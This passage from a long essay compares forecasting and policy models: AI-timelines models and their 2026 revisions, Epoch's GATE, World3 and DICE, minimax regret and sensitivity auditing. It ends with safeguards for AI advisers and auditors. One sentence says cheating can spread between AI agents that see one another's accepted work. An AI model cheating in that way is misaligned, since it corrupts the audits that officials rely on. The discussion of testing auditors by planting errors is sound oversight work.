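The parameter β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5 and efficiency has quadrupled, the same effort produces half as much growth. The improved software raises effective compute, and the loop repeats. A Monte Carlo analysis gives a range of dates for an "automated coder", which is AI so useful that the company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it for coding.

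With Lifland's median settings, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, three to five years later than the old model did. The team said improvements to the modelling had changed their views more than new data had. About two years of the difference came from assuming that early AI systems have a smaller effect on research, and about one year came from including the computing power that experiments need.

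In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa examined how sensitive the new model is to its 33 parameters. One of them, which controls whether doublings get easier, could move the model's predicted date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa built an alternative with eight parameters and no such acceleration, and its median date for automating 99 per cent of AI research was late 2032. This suggests that the broad conclusion doesn't depend on the disputed curve, but Kwa called his parameter values educated guesses and had no earlier period of substantial automation to test them against.

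### Three revisions in 2026

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two more ways to estimate the date, one by extrapolating AI companies' revenue and the other by extrapolating uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo thought uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Reaching 20 would then take 4.2 doublings, which gives May 2028.

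The result depends heavily on the starting value. An uplift of 4, which Anthropic's employees reported in a survey, gives autumn 2027. An uplift of 1.04, the low end of METR's measurements, gives spring 2030, though METR thought its figures were too low.

Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident when he found that all three methods gave similar dates, but he had chosen the parameters for all of them. Modellers rarely admit that they may have tuned their parameters, but in a footnote to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecasters acknowledged that they might have been "subconsciously biased" towards their existing views. They had tried not to look at results while choosing parameters, although Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before he set his.

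The three authors still disagreed widely. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027. Lifland's was January 2030, and he gave a 10 per cent chance that it would take until after October 2070.

Less than three months later they changed their minds again, mainly because of a METR study of Anthropic. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that scores on a combined measure of capability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

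Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this report to estimate, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. A rough calculation gives the same figure, since 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 in a factor of 1.9 is about 0.7. If the true factor were 1.1, the same calculation would give 1.08, which is hardly any acceleration.

All the authors now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

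Their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of an acceleration of 1.7 by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive. They therefore kept only the simulated runs that matched the observed acceleration, and the median date for the AI researcher in those runs was February 2027. Discarding runs that conflict with the evidence is sound if the equations are right, but such a surprise is also a reason to doubt the equations, and they could not establish why the model had been wrong. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, so the forecast of rapid progress doesn't depend on the filtered model alone, though most of these extrapolations do depend on the recent acceleration being real and continuing.

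The authors also want companies to pause or slow AI development, and early dates make that case more urgent. This is a reason to check their choices carefully, but it is weak evidence that they tuned the model to produce early dates, because the same group had published a model with much later dates in December 2025.

### GATE, an integrated assessment model of automation

The research group Epoch AI asks what automation would do to the economy. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), it describes an integrated assessment model with the same basic design as DICE. An imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption, ordinary capital, computing equipment and AI research. In outline, the model consists of three relationships:

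effective compute = physical compute × efficiency of the software

output = F(capital, work done by people and AI, fixed resources)

welfare = sum over all years of consumption × discount factor

More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks and do them more productively. The extra output pays for more computing equipment. The function F has constant returns to scale, so output doubles if all three inputs double. Land and other fixed resources cannot double. Users can let this limit slow growth, as it did in Nordhaus's reply to World3.

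GATE's users can choose only between two extremes for workers whose tasks AI takes over: they all move to other tasks, or they all leave the workforce. Suppose an economy needs equal amounts of two tasks and has 50 people doing each, and AI then does one of them at almost no cost. Output doubles if the displaced workers move to the other task, but stays the same if they leave the workforce.

Epoch AI lists many other simplifications. The model leaves out shortages of training data, new kinds of work and technical progress unrelated to AI. It assumes investors have perfect foresight unless the user switches on uncertainty. Its planner maximises the consumption of one representative household, so the model, like DICE, would not show whether the owners of computer chips received the whole gain.

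### How these models compare with World3 and DICE

All four models depend on judgement. The AI Futures Project says that data support only some of its values and calls the rest "intuitive guesses". The World3 team had to guess its physical limits, and half of DICE's damage at 3°C comes from additions to the published estimates. Epoch AI suggests values for GATE and gives reasons for them. The share of guessed parameters is a poor guide to how much the guesses matter, because one guess can outweigh all the measured values, as DICE's discount rate does and as Kwa found for the parameter that controls doublings.

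The newer models are easier to inspect than World3 was in 1972. Anyone can change the inputs of GATE or the AI Futures model on a website, and titotal could read the original forecasting code within weeks of its release. The evidence behind the November forecast is less open. According to 凤凰网, METR concluded that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, but removed the supporting details from its public report. Readers can change the 1.7 figure but cannot check where it came from, much as banks could not see the Uzbek data behind their climate scenarios.

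Researchers can check AI forecasts against events far sooner than they can check World3 or DICE. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75 per cent. The grade depends on what they count. A critic writing for Second Thoughts pointed out that the forecasters themselves estimated uplift at only 17 per cent of the predicted level, and that much of the average came from measures such as test scores and data-centre construction. A respondent noted that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the forecast.

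The end of 2027 will provide a fairly clear test of the November forecast, unless companies or governments slow development, as its authors want them to. GATE's projections of economic growth will take longer to test.

Many people read the story in *AI 2027* as a firm prediction, as newspapers had done with *The Limits to Growth*. The World3 team had disclaimed precise prediction, whereas Kokotajlo and colleagues said their goal was "predictive accuracy". But they regarded 2027 as the most likely single year, not the median, and added a note in November 2025 to make this clear. Scott Alexander, a co-author, had suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. A government that understood this would not have planned for 2027 as the expected date, but it would still have taken a considerable risk by ignoring the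 possibility.

In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland defended the detail. He said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific ones are useful even when a particular one is unlikely.

### Whether an explicit model is better than an opinion

The forecasters' main defence, which Forrester also gave Congress, is that other people can examine and correct a written model. The AI Futures Project argues that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". The forecasters add that everyone has to assume something about the future. A student who chooses law school, for example, is assuming that AI won't make the degree worthless, even if she never estimates the probability.

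Critics found a bug in the 2025 model that moved its forecast date by nine months, an error they could not have found in a bare opinion. But titotal worried that turning vague beliefs into precise yearly forecasts would make people overconfident. The model's initial result, August 2027, was more than two years earlier than the corrected one, and a reader who saw it beside sophisticated-looking graphs might have trusted it more than a forecaster's hunch.

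The defence also applies only to the extent that the forecast depends on the model. Kokotajlo has explained that the team first set the story in 2027 because of his median estimate, which drew on general arguments and a crude early model. They developed the story and the published model in parallel. When the later modelling helped push his median to 2028, they kept the original date, partly because rewriting the story would have taken a long time.

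Forecasters also use judgement after running a model. In December 2025 Lifland moved his forecast from the model's result of late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages. He published the adjustment and his reasons, so others could dispute them, but the adjustment had no code that they could check for errors.

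## Methods for advising when a model cannot be trusted to predict

A government may have to decide on a dam or a carbon tax even when nobody trusts the relevant forecasts. Several methods use models to compare policies in that situation, or to show what a recommendation depends on. Each reduces at least one of the three risks but also gives a determined official a new way to influence the result.

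### Looking for a policy that rarely fails

Robust decision making is meant for problems in which experts disagree about the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, stopped asking what the future will bring and asked which actions today would work acceptably in many possible futures. The procedure has four steps:

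1. List the possible policies, the uncertainties, the ways of judging outcomes and the relationships that connect them.
2. Run each policy through hundreds to millions of combinations of assumptions.
3. Search for futures in which a promising policy does much worse than the alternatives.
4. Change the policy to cope with those futures, and repeat.

The three RAND researchers tried this on global economic development and the environment. They judged each future by four measures, which covered either rich countries or the whole world, and either included or left out environmental damage. No fixed plan did well enough, so they settled on a policy that sets ten-year environmental targets and adjusts the steps for meeting them every year, within a limit on cost. Colleagues standing in for the interested parties then invented surprises to test the policy, and the team described the futures in which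 it would still fail.

The method guards against false precision because it never relies on a single best estimate. But all the futures came from one model, Wonderland, which uses system dynamics as World3 does. Generating them could not show whether the model's equations were right, just as the million runs of World3 could not do so for its equations. Lempert and colleagues said that the analysis was not detailed enough to act on.

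There is more evidence that officials use robust decision making than that it improves their decisions. Napa Watersheds' *Iterative Steps of Robust Decision Making* (2021) announces a guide to such methods for planners at the US Bureau of Reclamation, a federal water agency. Lempert's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025) still describes the aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. Researchers could test whether the method achieves this by giving two teams only the information available in 1980. One team would plan for its best estimate, and the other would use robust decision making. The researchers would then compare what each plan would have cost given what happened next. They would need many separate cases, because one team could be lucky.

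### The smallest worst regret

Regret is the gap between what a policy costs and what the best policy for that future would have cost. The minimax-regret rule picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose a government must choose between weak and strong action against a harm that may turn out severe or mild:

| Policy | Cost if severe | Cost if mild | Regret if severe | Regret if mild |
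|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak action | 100 | 10 | 60 | 0 |
| Strong action | 40 | 30 | 0 | 20 |

The largest regret is 60 for weak action and 20 for strong action, so the rule picks strong action. The rule needs no probabilities, which is useful when nobody can defend any. But if the government had good evidence that the chance of severe harm was only 10 per cent, ignoring that evidence would be wasteful, because weak action would cost 19 on average and strong action 31.

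Minimax regret is less cautious than planning for the worst case. If strong action cost 95 when the harm was severe and 90 when it was mild, and weak action cost 100 and 10, a planner who looked only at the highest possible cost would choose strong action. But the largest regret from strong action would be 80, compared with 5 from weak action, so a planner using minimax regret would choose weak action.

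An adjustable policy often does better than either fixed one. Suppose the government starts with weak action and strengthens it if early damage is serious, at a total cost of 55 if the harm is severe and 15 if it is mild. The largest regret then falls to 15. This depends on the early damage appearing in time to act on it, and the delays in World3 are long enough that it might not.

Adding a policy that the rule rejects can also change its choice between the others. In the original choice between weak and strong action, suppose someone adds a third policy that would earn 50 if the harm is mild and lose 200 if it is severe. Its largest regret is 160, so the rule rejects it. But it raises the best available result in the mild case to 50, which gives strong action a regret of 80 in that case and weak action a regret of 60. The rule therefore switches to weak action. An adviser who wanted weak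 action could get it by proposing a policy that the rule would reject.

### Forty-two versions of the climate problem

DeCanio and colleagues applied minimax regret to climate policy using six climate models and seven discount rates, from 1 to 7 per cent. For each of the 42 combinations, they calculated the best path of emission cuts. They then worked out what each path, and a policy of no cuts, would cost if a different combination were correct.

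In one of the climate models, with a discount rate of 1 per cent, making no emissions cuts costs 42 per cent of the present value of future world output. The best path costs 3.5 per cent, so the regret from making no cuts is 38.5 percentage points. With a discount rate of 5 per cent, the two costs are 0.79 and 0.51 per cent, and the regret is 0.28 points.

In the middle case for costs and damages, the rule chose a path calculated with a 2 per cent discount rate. That path's regret was at most about 0.27 points across the 42 combinations. The rule also chose a 2 per cent path in the other eight cases, and peak warming stayed below 2°C in seven of the nine cases. DeCanio and colleagues suggest that people with incompatible ethical views might accept such a policy, since none of them would consider it very far from the best.

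That is an advantage over letting one economist pick the rate. But the seven rates have very unequal influence, because mistakes cause much larger losses when the future counts heavily. If the 1 per cent rate is left out of the published results for the middle case, the rule picks a path calculated at 3 per cent instead. The team had considered going down to zero, but their optimisation has no solution there, so they used 1 per cent as an approximation. This choice, made for mathematical reasons, helped determine how much the policy favours later generations.

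A rule that minimises the largest regret can protect only against the futures included in the analysis, and this analysis also left out some that could matter more than the discount rate. Every combination started from the high emissions of RCP8.5, extended beyond 2100, which makes strong cuts look more valuable. Every combination also assumed that damage rises with the square of temperature, which excluded the much steeper curve that Weitzman proposed. The team acknowledged that emissions and the shape of the damage function were uncertain.

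### Reports that answer half the question

Most official climate advice does not compare policies this way. Manski (2026), in *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy*, complains of "dueling certitudes", contradictory predictions that rest on different assumptions. His examples are two American reports from 2025. The Department of Energy commissioned one from five scientists known for contrarian views. The National Academies produced the other, in which sixteen researchers defended the finding that greenhouse gases endanger health and welfare.

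Manski found that the Academies' report described the damage from warming without discussing the cost of cutting emissions, while the Department of Energy's report emphasised the cost and played down the damage. A minister who read both would still not know how much to cut emissions.

One passage in the Department of Energy's report connects the policy decision to the uncertain number, as Manski wants. It says that no emission controls are economically justified if doubling carbon dioxide warms the planet by less than 2°C, and that immediate, aggressive controls become more imperative above 4.5°C. But the report then opposes regulating vehicle emissions because American action alone would have too little effect. Manski replies that others have long used the same fact to argue for countries acting together.

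He treats the two reports too evenly. The Academies' committee had to say whether emissions endanger people, which it could do without estimating the cost of cutting them. The evidence that emissions warm the planet is also far stronger than the evidence for any damage function, so confidence about warming is much easier to justify. His criticism is fairer as a warning to officials, who need estimates of both costs and damages before choosing a policy.

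### What a trade-off curve reveals

Even a careful comparison of policies can hide a value choice if it ends by naming one best policy. In *A Skeptic's Guide to Computer Models*, Sterman (1985) pointed out that a model needs an objective before it can be used to find the best policy, and that anything left out of the model is treated as worthless. A model used to find the cheapest sites for sewage works along a river gives fishing no value unless someone includes it.

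A trade-off curve shows the best result available on one objective for each level of another. Costa-Alves and colleagues drew such a curve for World3 after calibrating it. They used a computer to choose, every decade from 2000 to 2100, how to divide industrial output among farming, services, consumption and new factories. The objectives were human welfare and a small ecological footprint, measured by the land that human activity requires.

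The policy with the smallest footprint had a footprint only about a fifth smaller than that of the welfare-maximising policy, and it gave up about two-fifths of the welfare. A policy in between achieved about half of that reduction, or roughly a tenth, and kept more than nine-tenths of the welfare. An official who saw only the welfare-maximising policy would not know that this option existed.

The curve shows the trade-off between welfare and footprint, but not the other value choices built into it. The team discounted both objectives at 2 per cent a year, so results fifty years ahead count for just over a third as much as results today. They acknowledge that a lower rate would shift the whole curve. They also multiplied welfare per person by the number of people, so a large population can score higher than a smaller one whose members live better.

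A reader who disagrees with either choice can change it and plot a new curve. The code is public, and the calibration and policy search together take about four minutes on a single processor core. Costa-Alves and colleagues do not think World3 is detailed enough to guide real policy, so their curve is better evidence for the method than for any particular division of output.

### Auditing the question as well as the numbers

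Ordinary sensitivity analysis varies uncertain numbers, so it would not reveal that a model counts people in a disputed way. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) sets out seven rules for a wider check called sensitivity auditing. An auditor checks whether the model clarifies the issue or only lends authority to an argument, looks for unstated assumptions, and watches for poor inputs behind impressive outputs. The other four rules are to find the sensitive assumptions before critics do, to be transparent, to check that the calculation addresses the right problem, and to vary all the assumptions together. People affected by the decision take part in the audit alongside the experts.

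In 2000 the Dutch Health Council reported an association between living near overhead power lines and childhood leukaemia. A ministry asked the public health institute how many cases the lines would cause if the association were causal. The institute estimated 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, compared with about 110 cases a year nationwide.

De Jong and colleagues later traced 35 assumptions behind that figure. A workshop that included the institute's own experts ranked them by influence and scored the evidence for each. The most influential assumptions had the weakest support, and the one ranked first was that power lines cause leukaemia. If they don't, the correct figure is zero, which is well outside the published range. The ministry had put that assumption into its question, so varying the numbers in the institute's calculation would not have revealed it.

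The scoring helps guard against false precision. It uses five-point scales, one of which runs from direct measurement of a large sample down to crude speculation. The single coefficient in DICE's damage function hides the difference between the part that Barrage and Nordhaus derived from published estimates and the half-point they added by judgement. On that scale, the half-point would score near the bottom and the derived part would score higher.

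Auditors also ask who wanted the model and why, because the answers can help them judge whether it was tuned. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) proposes that journals and government agencies could require modellers to discuss a model's purpose, its funding and the processes it leaves out. Such disclosures can give reviewers a reason to look harder, but they don't prove that the model was tuned.

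Opponents of a policy can exploit doubt as well. The official who ended the US government's common value for carbon in 2025 gave uncertainty as a reason. If a government audits only the models it dislikes, the audit becomes another way to get the result it wants. The Dutch case shows that auditing can find weak assumptions, but it doesn't show that the ministry made a better decision as a result.

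### When models agree

Governments can also commission rival models. The teams agree on common inputs, run their models and compare the results. If the results differ, the teams can swap equations one at a time until they find the cause. For instance, changing the damage function in DICE nearly doubled its estimate of the social cost of carbon.

Agreement between models is hard to interpret. *The Case for Repeatable Analysis with Energy Economy Optimization Models* (DeCarolis, Hunter and Sreepathi, 2012) calls comparing models "a weak form of validation" because it tests them against each other rather than against the world.

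Averaging projections doesn't correct for assumptions that the models share. Suppose three models use the same damage function and project a loss of 2 per cent, while a fourth projects 10 per cent. The average is 4 per cent, which none of the models supports, and it counts the shared function three times. Manski would keep the projections separate and use minimax regret. But one badly built model could then determine the decision, whereas it would have only a quarter of the weight in an average. Somebody still has to exclude models that conflict with good evidence, as the IPCC did in effect when it adjusted for climate models that projected too much warming.

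Rival modelers also need access to each other's code and data. When DeCarolis and colleagues checked twelve energy and climate models in 2012, only three had code and data that anyone could download. DICE was one of the three, and other researchers had often modified it, but none of the modified versions in the review had public code. DeCarolis and colleagues recommended that modelers use software that logs every change and save a copy of the exact version used for each publication.

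### What to require from an AI adviser

A government could write these methods into its contract for an AI adviser. For the $1 billion flood barrier, an official rejected four versions of the analysis before the estimated benefit reached $1,059 million. Four requirements in the contract would have made that result much harder to misuse.

The adviser would have to supply working code and every input. A reviewer could then add the missing cost of upkeep and see the barrier fail. The adviser would also have to list its value settings on one page and show the result under reasonable alternatives. For example, raising the discount rate from 3 per cent back to 4 reduces the final estimate to $789 million.

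The record of discarded versions is the most important safeguard against tuning, because it would show the minister that the barrier had failed four times before it passed. Neither the official nor the AI system should be able to edit that record. Finally, a different AI system would produce a rival analysis, starting from the original question, without seeing the first system's model or learning which answer the official wants.

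The ministry could then apply minimax regret to the sixteen combinations of old and new assumptions. The benefit ranges from $512 million to $1,059 million, so the largest regret is $488 million from building the barrier and $59 million from not building it. Under this rule, the ministry would not build. But if the official adds a future in which the barrier prevents $3 billion of damage, the largest regret from not building rises to $2 billion, and the ministry would build.

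An extreme scenario may be realistic, since a rare flood could be disastrous, so the ministry cannot just forbid extreme scenarios. It could let both supporters and opponents of the flood barrier nominate scenarios, fix the list before anyone sees a result, and report which scenarios change the decision when they are left out.

These requirements work best when the adviser has built an explicit model. If the model simulates people, the adviser would have to supply the prompts and transcripts along with the code. If an adviser only gives an opinion, the ministry can ask it to write the opinion down as a model, but that model may be an after-the-fact justification. The ministry could still compare the model with a rival system's analysis.

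### An auditor with the same blind spots

AI could make it practical to audit models, which has always taken more skilled labour than anyone would pay for. DeCarolis and colleagues cite an average of one to ten errors per thousand lines of code, so a model with 20,000 lines could contain between 20 and 200. AI agents now rewrite very large programs in days, so a ministry could have one rebuild a model from its written description alone and compare the results with the original's.

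If a new program written from a model's description gives different results from the original program, the description has left something out or one of the programs contains an error. Such a test could have exposed the altered coal price that Keepin found in IIASA's input files. It would not catch a bad assumption stated in the description, because the new program would include it too. To catch one, the auditor has to question the assumptions and try different equations.

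An AI auditor may also share the adviser's blind spots. Suppose an auditor finds 80 per cent of the errors it can notice, but half of the adviser's errors are of a kind that neither system notices. The auditor then finds only 40 per cent of the adviser's errors. Three copies working separately would find just under 50 per cent, and adding more copies could not raise the share above 50 per cent. Three auditors with unrelated blind spots, each finding 80 per cent of all errors, would together find more than 99 per cent.

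Systems from different companies often make their largest forecasting errors on the same events, so they are not fully independent. Cheating can spread between agents that see one another's accepted work, so an auditor should not see earlier approvals.

A ministry can partly measure how well AI systems find faults in models by planting errors. Its staff could take a model they understand well, insert twenty faults like those critics have found in real models, and count how many each AI system detects. The faults might include a division by a number that can fall close to zero, faulty data for one country, and a benefit counted twice. Running the test on several systems would show whether they miss the same faults. But the staff can plant only faults they have thought of, so a good score would not show that a system could find new ones.

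### When a minister wants one number

These methods produce more material than a minister will read. Manski notes that climate modellers have believed policymakers need single forecasts. Officials sometimes do need one figure, as American agencies did when they compared a regulation's costs with its benefits. Publishing a range beside that figure may not help much, because calling one value central, as the working group did for the social cost of carbon in 2010, makes the others easy to ignore.

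An adviser can still use minimax regret to recommend one policy without resolving the disagreement about the future. Lempert (2015) argues that computers should be used to help people discuss a decision, "not to dictate conclusions". A single number can help that discussion if it gives the point at which the decision changes.

For the flood barrier, that number could be the damage it must prevent in its first year to be worth $1 billion. The figure is $39 million under the original assumptions about growth, discounting and the barrier's life, and $22 million, before upkeep, under the official's more favourable ones. The official also raised the estimate of first-year damage from $20 million to $23 million. A minister can ask to see the repair bills and lost wages behind that extra $3 million, which is much easier than judging a present value of $1,059 million.
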